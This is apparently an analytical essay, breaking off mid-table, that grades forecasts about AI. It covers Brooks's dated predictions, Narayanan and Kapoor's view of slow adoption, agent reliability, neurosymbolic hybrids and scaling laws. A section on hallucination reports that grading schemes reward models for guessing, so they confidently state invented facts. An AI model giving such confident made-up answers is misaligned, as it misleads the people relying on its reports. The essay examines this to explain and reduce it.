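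Planning problems with disguised names also test unfamiliar wording, and the drop in performance on them has shrunk quickly. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer tasks with disguised names, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent fewer. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* that models writing a planning program instead of a plan sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the words.

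## Did predictions about reliability, robots and economic effects do better?

Skeptics who doubted that AI would soon be useful in practice have a better record than those who claimed that neural networks could not learn certain things. Households still have no general-purpose robots, chatbots still state falsehoods, and economists can barely detect AI's effect in productivity figures. But many of these predictions were hard to get wrong, either because they gave only the earliest date by which something might happen or because new technologies usually spread slowly.

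### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He wrote in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. He dated most of the predictions "no earlier than" a certain year and some "by" a certain year, and marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

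Brooks keeps the original wording of his predictions and marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that the list had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He updated the grades that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction of 2018 | Date | Situation in mid-2026 |
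|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo has offered something very similar in San Francisco since about 2024. |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | The share was under 8.5% in 2025. |
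| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts LLMs. |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Brooks knows of no demonstration. |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Brooks knows of no dependable demonstration of even one task. |
| Robot that carries parcels from the van into the house | Laboratory: not before 2025. In use: not before 2028 | Brooks knows of no plausible demonstration. |

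A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that date. Brooks was right about electric cars, yet he calls himself "way too optimistic", and "not before 2040" would have looked just as accurate by now. The number of correct entries is therefore a poor measure of how well he judged the timing. He did take a risk in 2018, because the car industry expected much faster progress. He collected 20 forecasts about self-driving from executives. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his count none of those came true.

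Brooks graded himself most generously on the prediction that bears most directly on deep learning. He counts LLMs as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, but LLMs are deep learning, and he had thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI. He was right that the key idea was already in print, since Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017. But as worded, the prediction has not yet come true and has about a year left.

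He also did badly at forecasting enthusiasm and investment. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman expects data-centre construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

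### Who is driving the taxi?

Brooks admits that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he did not expect before 2032. He does not count this as a plain error because people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. In January 2025 he created a grade, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but rely on undisclosed human help.

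Brooks isn't simply monster-barring, because in 2018 the companies themselves were promising cars that needed no human input, and he is holding them to that original meaning of "driverless". The distinction also matters in practice. When much of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but some first asked remote staff for confirmation, which a taxi with a driver would not need to do. The requests piled up and stationary cars blocked the streets.

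He has not applied the distinction consistently. In summer 2026 he agreed to count services with remote help towards his 50-city prediction, which was safe either way. If he did the same for the 2032 entry, his only remaining defence would be that Waymo sometimes chooses where passengers get in and out. That defence is weak, so the fairest grade is that he was about eight years too pessimistic.

His newer prediction is better. In March 2025 he wrote that the rate of human intervention would decide whether driverless taxis make money. A company that became profitable while its cars often called for help would prove him wrong, but outsiders can't easily check because the companies don't publish the rate.

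### Robots in factories and homes

Brooks also predicted in March 2025 that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He knows the problem well, having built humanoid robots since 1992 and sold thousands to factories, but he also runs a company whose warehouse robots are not humanoid. He thinks today's developers are collecting the wrong data. Their robots mostly learn to pinch objects, whereas people can find things by touch and handle several small objects in one hand.

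Recent trials have gone better than his tone suggests. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

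Neither trial refutes Brooks. The first was a proof of concept in a factory, and the second involved no physical robot. A production line also lacks the clutter, stairs and unfamiliar door handles that a four-year-old can cope with in a home. But "pathetic" is hard to score, and Brooks accepts that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. He could make the prediction easier to score by naming a few of the hand tasks he describes and a success rate that would change his mind.

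### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a theory of why useful technology spreads slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan sets out four stages:

1. **Methods.** Researchers make models more capable.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the models into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
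3. **Early adoption.** Individuals try the products and learn what works.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, training and laws change to suit the technology.

The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around motors that could stand anywhere, which took about 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and testing slow adoption further. The original essay, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's critical reply *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

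Narayanan calls AI "normal" but compares its eventual effects to those of the industrial revolution, and says that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics. They doubt that any one capability will suddenly put people out of work. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software engineering as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver something they can answer for. AI mainly speeds up the writing.

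Narayanan estimates that writing code is about a third of engineers' work, which limits the gain. If AI writes code ten times as fast, a job that took one unit of time now takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7, so each engineer can do 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times as much. Even if writing code took no time, each engineer could do only 1.5 times as much. Employment would fall only if demand for software grew by less than engineers' productivity.

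Some projects in 2026 went much faster than this. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work. He estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. But he was rewriting an existing program, so most decisions about what it should do had already been made, and he could check the new version against the old one. The result fits the theory, though it also shows that a third is only an average.

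### The economy in late 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

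These figures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In his 2025 slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimated that people used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, total productivity would rise by only 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

Employment has not collapsed either. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who discussed their essay on engineers, agreed that the data did not show mass unemployment. Narayanan adds that every company they examined that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure. He also points out that the number of radiologists has grown despite a famous forecast that they would disappear. Translators' employment, he notes, has stayed roughly stable even though machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago.

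Call centres are the clearest exception. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Much of this work is following a procedure that someone else designed, so the sandwich theory implies that losses should appear there first. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a stronger case if they had ranked occupations in advance by how much of the work lies in the middle layer.

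### Was slow adoption a novel prediction?

Most economic historians would expect any technology to be adopted slowly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of US households and the telephone about six, although newer technologies have spread faster. A year and a half without an economic transformation is therefore weak evidence for a prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

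Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call their worldview "almost tautological" but say it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence soon find a contrary view equally obvious. They also told readers disappointed by GPT-5 not to treat it as support for their thesis, because the thesis concerns adoption, not whether the latest model is impressive. Marcus did count GPT-5 as a success for his predictions.

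Narayanan and Kapoor have made one prediction that is novel by the standard used here. They predict that large job losses will not come soon after models master a profession's main technical skill, whereas people who think sufficiently capable AI will work as a drop-in replacement for employees should expect such losses. Software is the best test so far because coding agents improved so quickly and face few regulations. The evidence so far favors Narayanan and Kapoor, but the agents have been this good for only about a year, and companies may need longer than that to cut jobs.

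Narayanan says their framework applies unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself. If jobs vanished after such a breakthrough, he could say that the framework no longer applied. He reduces this problem by also predicting that self-improving AI would not suddenly put everyone out of work. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also said he would change his view significantly if a general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether this test has been met depends on how often an assistant must succeed to count as working.

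Narayanan was less successful about capability. In the same July 2026 lecture, he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs followed within five months. He had called his explanation a hypothesis that needed testing, and it is debatable how surprising the ideas in those proofs are. Still, "nowhere close" looks wrong. The proofs don't affect his claims about jobs.

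### Do models still invent facts?

Marcus's prediction that nobody would solve hallucinations has been right every year so far. Brooks agreed. He had once asked ChatGPT for help with a compiler, and its detailed instructions used functions that did not exist. But the claim that models will keep inventing some facts is much weaker than the claim that they cannot become more truthful.

The error rates have not fallen steadily. On an OpenAI test of questions about public figures, o1 gave false answers 16 per cent of the time and its successor, o3, 33 per cent. Although o3 was better at reasoning, it was evidently no better at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly.

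*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, blames the way developers grade models. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which means p > t.

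With t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points and the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions and got 26 per cent wrong. It also got slightly fewer right than o4-mini, so its lower error rate came from answering fewer questions. Of the answers it did give, 54 per cent were wrong (26 ÷ 48). This suggests that developers can considerably reduce the number of answers LLMs make up without replacing LLMs, but not that they can eliminate the problem.

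Chatbots still get some everyday questions wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported comparable results on the website.

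The 14 per cent is not a hallucination rate, because it includes errors such as outdated polling dates, which the chatbots did not invent. An outdated date can still make a voter miss the deadline. The large gap between chatbots is also evidence that such errors are not a fixed property of LLMs. Brooks thinks that more training will not necessarily help and that companies will have to constrain models with sources and checks. Checks clearly help, but the lower error rate of GPT-5-thinking-mini suggests that training can help too.

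### What would count as reliable?

One fair success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, but the claim that it does not do the task reliably can survive any number of successes unless the critic specifies the task and what error rate is too high. A critic who switches from the first claim to the second after a model succeeds has therefore chosen a claim that is harder to refute. This is not always a retreat, since untrustworthy answers were already among Marcus's ten limits in 2018.

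Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues supplied some of the missing measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, five times each. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. Their consistency score for an agent that succeeds on a task with probability p is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

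Accuracy alone does not show this difference. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might solve the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, which gives a consistency of 1, and a company could safely use it for those tasks. Or it might have a 70 per cent chance of solving each task, which gives a consistency of 0.16, so somebody would have to check all its work.

The models' accuracy rose sharply over the two years, but overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan. The models became better at judging their own confidence and broke fewer rules, but their consistency hardly improved. The result is useful, but it partly reflects how reliability was scored. A weak model that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency, while a better model that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. Some of the other measures were already near their maximum. Rabanser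 and colleagues also used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks.

They suggest that the acceptable error rate should depend on whether a person checks the work. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be useful as an assistant but dangerous as a replacement for a person. In aviation, the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such standards take many trials to test. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

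The natural standard for reliability in ordinary work is the people who do that work now. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* criticizes Marcus for measuring both human minds and language models against an ideal computer instead of realistic alternatives. A fair test of the claim that a system is "not reliable" would give the same new cases to the system and to experienced workers using their usual tools, and weight each error by the harm it does. The claim would be false for that job if the system's errors did less total harm than the workers' errors, counting the harm from errors that people fail to catch because a machine made them.

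Driverless taxis have come closest to such a test. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Waymo wrote the study with the insurer Swiss Re, and its cars had remote staff to call on, but a critic who says they are less safe than human drivers now needs better figures than these. The critic could still call them unreliable in a power cut, when human drivers treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign and carry on.

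## Do systems that combine LLMs with tools vindicate the skeptics?

Systems that combine LLMs with tools only partly vindicate the skeptics. LLMs do much better at long, exact procedures when they can run ordinary software, as Marcus's theory implied. But networks have also learned to reason at length without such help, and deep learning laboratories were building their own hybrids before Marcus and Kambhampati published detailed proposals for combining LLMs with symbolic systems.

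### The case for vindication

Marcus made his fullest case in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems generalise well but do not learn.
2. By late 2024, training larger LLMs on more text was bringing smaller improvements.
3. Newer models improved because companies let them run Python programs and borrowed older techniques such as search and repeated attempts.
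4. These are symbolic methods, so the industry has adopted the kind of hybrid he recommended.

Chollet also calls an LLM with a code interpreter "obviously" neurosymbolic, and applies the same label to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He interpreted o3's success as a form of program search. Valmeekam and colleagues, from Kambhampati's group, similarly guessed that o1 was "in the same vein as AlphaGo", with chains of thought in place of moves.

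Marcus had good reason to feel vindicated, because prominent opponents argued against hybrid systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, in 2018 compared building them to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of making an electric car. He credited recent progress to "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". A Python interpreter added to an LLM is a program of that kind. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

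The table compares each network with and without parts that people wrote by hand. The Grok 4 scores come from its developer, xAI, and the Go ratings come from DeepMind.

| System and test | Learned | Built by hand | Network alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, school mathematics contest | Reasoning in text | A vote among several answers | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ARC-AGI-1 | Writing and revising programs | Python and a procedure for keeping the best programs | 14% | 53.6% |
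| Grok 4, Humanity's Last Exam | Reasoning and using tools | Python and web search | 25% | 39% |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | Judging moves and positions | The rules and a search through future moves | 3,055 points | 5,185 points |

### Reasoning without tools

R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, works entirely in text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training. DeepSeek started with an LLM that had learned to predict text and had it attempt each question 16 times. A simple program gave each attempt a reward, r, mainly for a correct answer. Training then strengthened or weakened each attempt according to its advantage:

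A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The correct attempts then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the hand-written vote added only nine more points.

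During training, R1-Zero also began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not taught it to. Six months earlier, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) had called LLMs "constitutionally incapable of checking their own work". That claim now looks wrong, even though LLMs' checks often miss mistakes.

The guesses about hidden search were probably wrong too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI's Nat McAleese said its reasoning models were still "just" LLMs with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried an AlphaGo-style search but abandoned it, because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game and DeepSeek could not train a good enough network to judge unfinished answers. Search can still help, though. *DeepSearch*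 (2025) used it while training a small model, which set a record for its size in mathematics with less than a fifth of the computing time. But DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason well without search.

Kambhampati and colleagues make the skeptics' best reply, that a symbolic checker marked the answers during training. The checker was essential, but when a network learns to recognise cats, a program also compares its output with the right label. If marking answers makes a system neurosymbolic, then deep learning was always neurosymbolic and the skeptics had no reason to object to it.

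The network mattered as well. DeepSeek first tried smaller models, which did not improve meaningfully on the contest, whereas larger models improved substantially. A later run did improve a small model that already specialised in mathematics.

R1 is also a counterexample to an objection LeCun had made to hybrids. He argued that logic is incompatible with how networks learn because it is "discrete and non differentiable". A statement is either proved or not, so small changes in the weights produce no gradual improvement for training to follow. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only needs a score from the checker, which it uses to adjust how likely the network is to write each word.

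### Writing and running code

Among the skeptics' theories, Marcus's best fits the results from systems that combine LLMs with tools. If networks are bad at applying a rule exactly over many steps, letting them run code should fix the problem, and it did for the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models that failed with eight disks could write a short program that solved the puzzle with 15.

But the network wrote the program. A program that works for n disks is a rule with a variable in it, which is what Marcus thought networks had trouble learning. He could reply that the Tower of Hanoi is famous and that the models had memorised the solution. ARC puzzles are a better test because each has its own rule.

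*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a 2024 system in which Claude wrote many Python programs for each puzzle. The system ran them on the examples, kept the most successful and had Claude revise them. This nearly quadrupled Claude's score, so Chollet was right that program search would help LLMs with these puzzles. The LLM contributed a great deal too, at least on ARC-AGI-2, where Frieder's LLM agents far outscored purely symbolic search, though on different puzzles.

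Marcus called Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, some of the most vindicating he had seen. Tools raised the score by about 14 points, but they included web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts. Marcus also thought the scores without tools were levelling off far below the maximum. Four months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 37.5 per cent without tools, almost as high as Grok 4's score with them.

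He also wrote that companies were building in the use of code "rather than learning it". This is only partly right, because engineers supply the interpreter but a model can learn when to use it and what code to write. For example, xAI trained Grok 4 Fast "end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning", as Willison (2025) noted.

### Go and the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It used one network to suggest moves, another to estimate who was winning, and a hand-written search to look ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Without search, its rating fell by 2,130 points, and under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 200,000. Search alone was not enough either. Go programs had used a similar method since 2006 without beating top professionals on equal terms.

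DeepMind described the later program as starting "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate). Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called such claims overstated. He had a point, because engineers had supplied the rules of the game and the search algorithm. But Sutton can also claim AlphaGo as a success for his view, because his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from additional computation.

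DeepMind's AlphaGeometry fits Marcus's description of a hybrid better. Its network suggests extra points to add to a diagram, and a hand-written engine deduces what follows. On 30 old problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the network's suggestions.

AlphaProof pairs a network that suggests proof steps with a search, and Lean checks the steps. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry had solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. Marcus praised the result but called it "a kind of cheat" that people had translated the problems into formal language for the programs.

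A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems with models that worked in ordinary language, without Lean or human translators. Google's model explored several lines of reasoning at once, but these better networks still outperformed the earlier, weaker one, which had used Lean to check its proofs.

### The proofs of 2026

In the 2026 proofs, models supplied most of the mathematical arguments and wrote the Lean code, while people had built Lean and much of its library. Lean can reject faulty steps and fill in routine ones, but it does not supply the idea for a difficult proof. Programs have searched for proofs without neural networks since the 1950s, and none solved a problem like Navier–Stokes, so the models were the decisive addition.

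They seem to have depended on Lean to different degrees. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. The Lean version followed the next day, so Lean apparently confirmed a finished argument. Lean probably contributed more to the Riemann proof, because Claude could revise a step whenever Lean rejected it. OpenAI may also have used Lean in training, in which case its models would have depended on Lean more than the dates suggest. Measuring Lean's contribution fairly would require training and running the same model without it.

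Lean's clearest contribution is confidence in the results, since mathematicians would need a very long time to check hundreds of difficult papers by hand. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended pairing LLMs with separate checkers in February 2024, and they were right about the value of the guarantees such checkers provide.

### "That is no longer an LLM"

Kambhampati's group kept its claim that LLMs can't plan by putting o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model". R1 counts against that distinction because it has an ordinary LLM architecture. The group's own definition makes the distinction look weaker still, since Valmeekam and colleagues described plain LLMs as large transformers fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. R1 differs mainly in what earns the reward.

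An earlier argument left even less room for refutation. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) dismissed improvements from fine-tuning on planning problems as "memory-based approximate retrieval" that did not prove LLMs could plan. By that rule, an LLM that learned to plan through such training would never count as planning. This rule is closer to monster-barring than the new category was, because it excludes the counterexample in advance.

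Supporters of scaling can also stretch their definitions by crediting "the model" with work that a code interpreter did. Hinton told the journalist Karen Hao in 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything". If "everything" includes calling any program that people have written, his claim is much weaker than it sounded. Reporting scores with and without tools prevents both sides from choosing whichever definition suits them.

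### Did the skeptics know which combination would work?

In 2023 Marcus and Douglas Lenat, the creator of Cyc, described five ways to combine LLMs with symbolic systems, including using a formal reasoner to check an LLM's answers and using symbolic systems to steer LLMs towards correct answers. Marcus rightly noted that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry resemble these proposals, although they used software other than Cyc.

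But OpenAI had already paired a language model with a proof checker in 2020, and one of the two researchers was Ilya Sutskever, a leading advocate of scaling. Predicting that such systems would succeed was not novel by the standard used here, because people in the rival camp expected it too. It is even harder to give Marcus credit for his broader advice. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, calls the field a "broad church", and an engineer can't work out what to build from a recommendation that covers AlphaGo, Cyc and a chatbot with a calculator.

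Kambhampati's proposal was more specific, and his group tested it. An LLM working with a checker solved 82 per cent of a sample of the block-stacking problems, whereas the best plain LLM solved 63 per cent of the full set. This approach could also be cheaper than using o1-preview, which cost $42 per 100 problems. GPT-4 cost less than $2, although repeated attempts would raise that figure. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that a checker improved o1's results too.

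The skeptics deserve more credit for their doubts about scale than for the designs that succeeded. Marcus and Chollet were right that larger text predictors would not be enough by themselves, and they said so when many researchers disagreed. Deep learning laboratories then found much of what was missing, often by training networks to do work that the skeptics wanted to give to symbolic software.

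Marcus has a more distinctive view that could still prove right. In his 2025 essay he wrote that LLMs might have a place in future systems but that "leaving them at the core may be a mistake". The Riemann proof counts against this, because Claude, an LLM, did most of the work on it. Marcus could make his claim testable by naming a task on which a system without an LLM at its core will beat the best LLM with tools.

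## Does the scaling programme pass the same test?

The scaling programme passes Lakatos's test more clearly than any version of skepticism does. Its supporters published equations for how well larger models would predict text, and the equations worked. But the equations don't show which abilities a model will gain or when, and some of the best-known advocates of deep learning predicted dates that were badly wrong.

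### The central claim

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* gives the hard core in its most general form: in the long run, general methods that make use of more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers built in what experts knew, made quick gains, and then lost to simpler systems that benefited more from faster computers. "In the long run" has no deadline, so no single defeat can refute the claim, a weakness it shares with Marcus's central claim.

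Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argued more specifically in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that once researchers have a type of network they can keep enlarging, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train bigger ones on more data. A network that predicts text first learns common words and then grammar. After that, it can reduce its errors only by learning facts and following arguments. For example, a network will predict the end of "She put the last egg in the cake, so at breakfast there were no..." better if it keeps track of the eggs.

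OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still holds a similar view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that today's varied techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Sutton, however, objected in a 2025 interview with Patel that LLMs depend on human writing, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs. The success of LLMs therefore supports Branwen's claim more directly than Sutton's.

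### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws describe a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Researchers average the loss over text the model has not seen.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They found that loss falls as a power of the computation, C, as long as the network's size and the amount of data grow too:

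L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2²⁰). Loss also fell as a power of the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and of the amount of data (exponent 0.095). The network's shape had little effect on the loss.

Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, and a critic who points them out is not contradicting it. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the curve must flatten eventually. Later researchers added a minimum that no amount of training can remove, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the unpredictability of the text itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the resulting form, in which A and α are positive constants:

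L(C) = L∞ + A/C^α

The 2020 paper also gave advice that turned out to be wrong. It recommended spending most additional computation on larger networks, so that ten times the computation would go into a network about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted this equation, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

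L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. By this equation, its limited data added about 0.25 to its loss and its limited size only 0.05. The researchers therefore trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same computation. This cut the data term to 0.16 and raised the size term to 0.08. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, scoring 67.5 per cent against 60 on a broad multiple-choice exam. The correction was a good example of principled revision, because supporters of scaling found an error in their own advice, used the new equation to predict that a smaller model would do better, and then built it.

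OpenAI took a similar risk with GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, it accurately predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The trend therefore still held a year after Marcus's warning, but a correct forecast of loss doesn't answer his objection that predicting words is not comprehension.

### From loss to abilities

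The GPT-4 report also shows how much harder it is to forecast abilities. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems fairly well from smaller runs. But larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task that required judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

Some surprises occur because steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the answer, raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises success on the whole task from about 0.5 per cent to about 61 per cent. This explains some jumps after the event, but a forecaster would still need to know beforehand which steps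 a task requires and how accuracy on them depends on loss.

When Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark. Pachocki himself accepts much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems he named with using loss to set limits on AI development. Among them are that loss is detached from practical tests and that nobody knows how low it can go. (All three work at the AI Futures Project, which published the dated scenario *AI 2027*.)

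### The change to reinforcement learning

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to such reports by saying "there is no wall".

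OpenAI had announced o1 two months before these reports, so it did not invent reasoning models to excuse the slowdown. In the announcement, it also reported a new regularity, that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computation used for reinforcement learning or for answering.

Some researchers had foreseen part of this. Sutton had stressed search as well as learning, and in 2021 Andy Jones found that for programs playing the board game Hex, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play. But the 2020 equations covered only pretraining, and it was the skeptics who had insisted that larger text predictors would not be enough.

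The change produced large gains, as figures for four OpenAI models show. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and the capability score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
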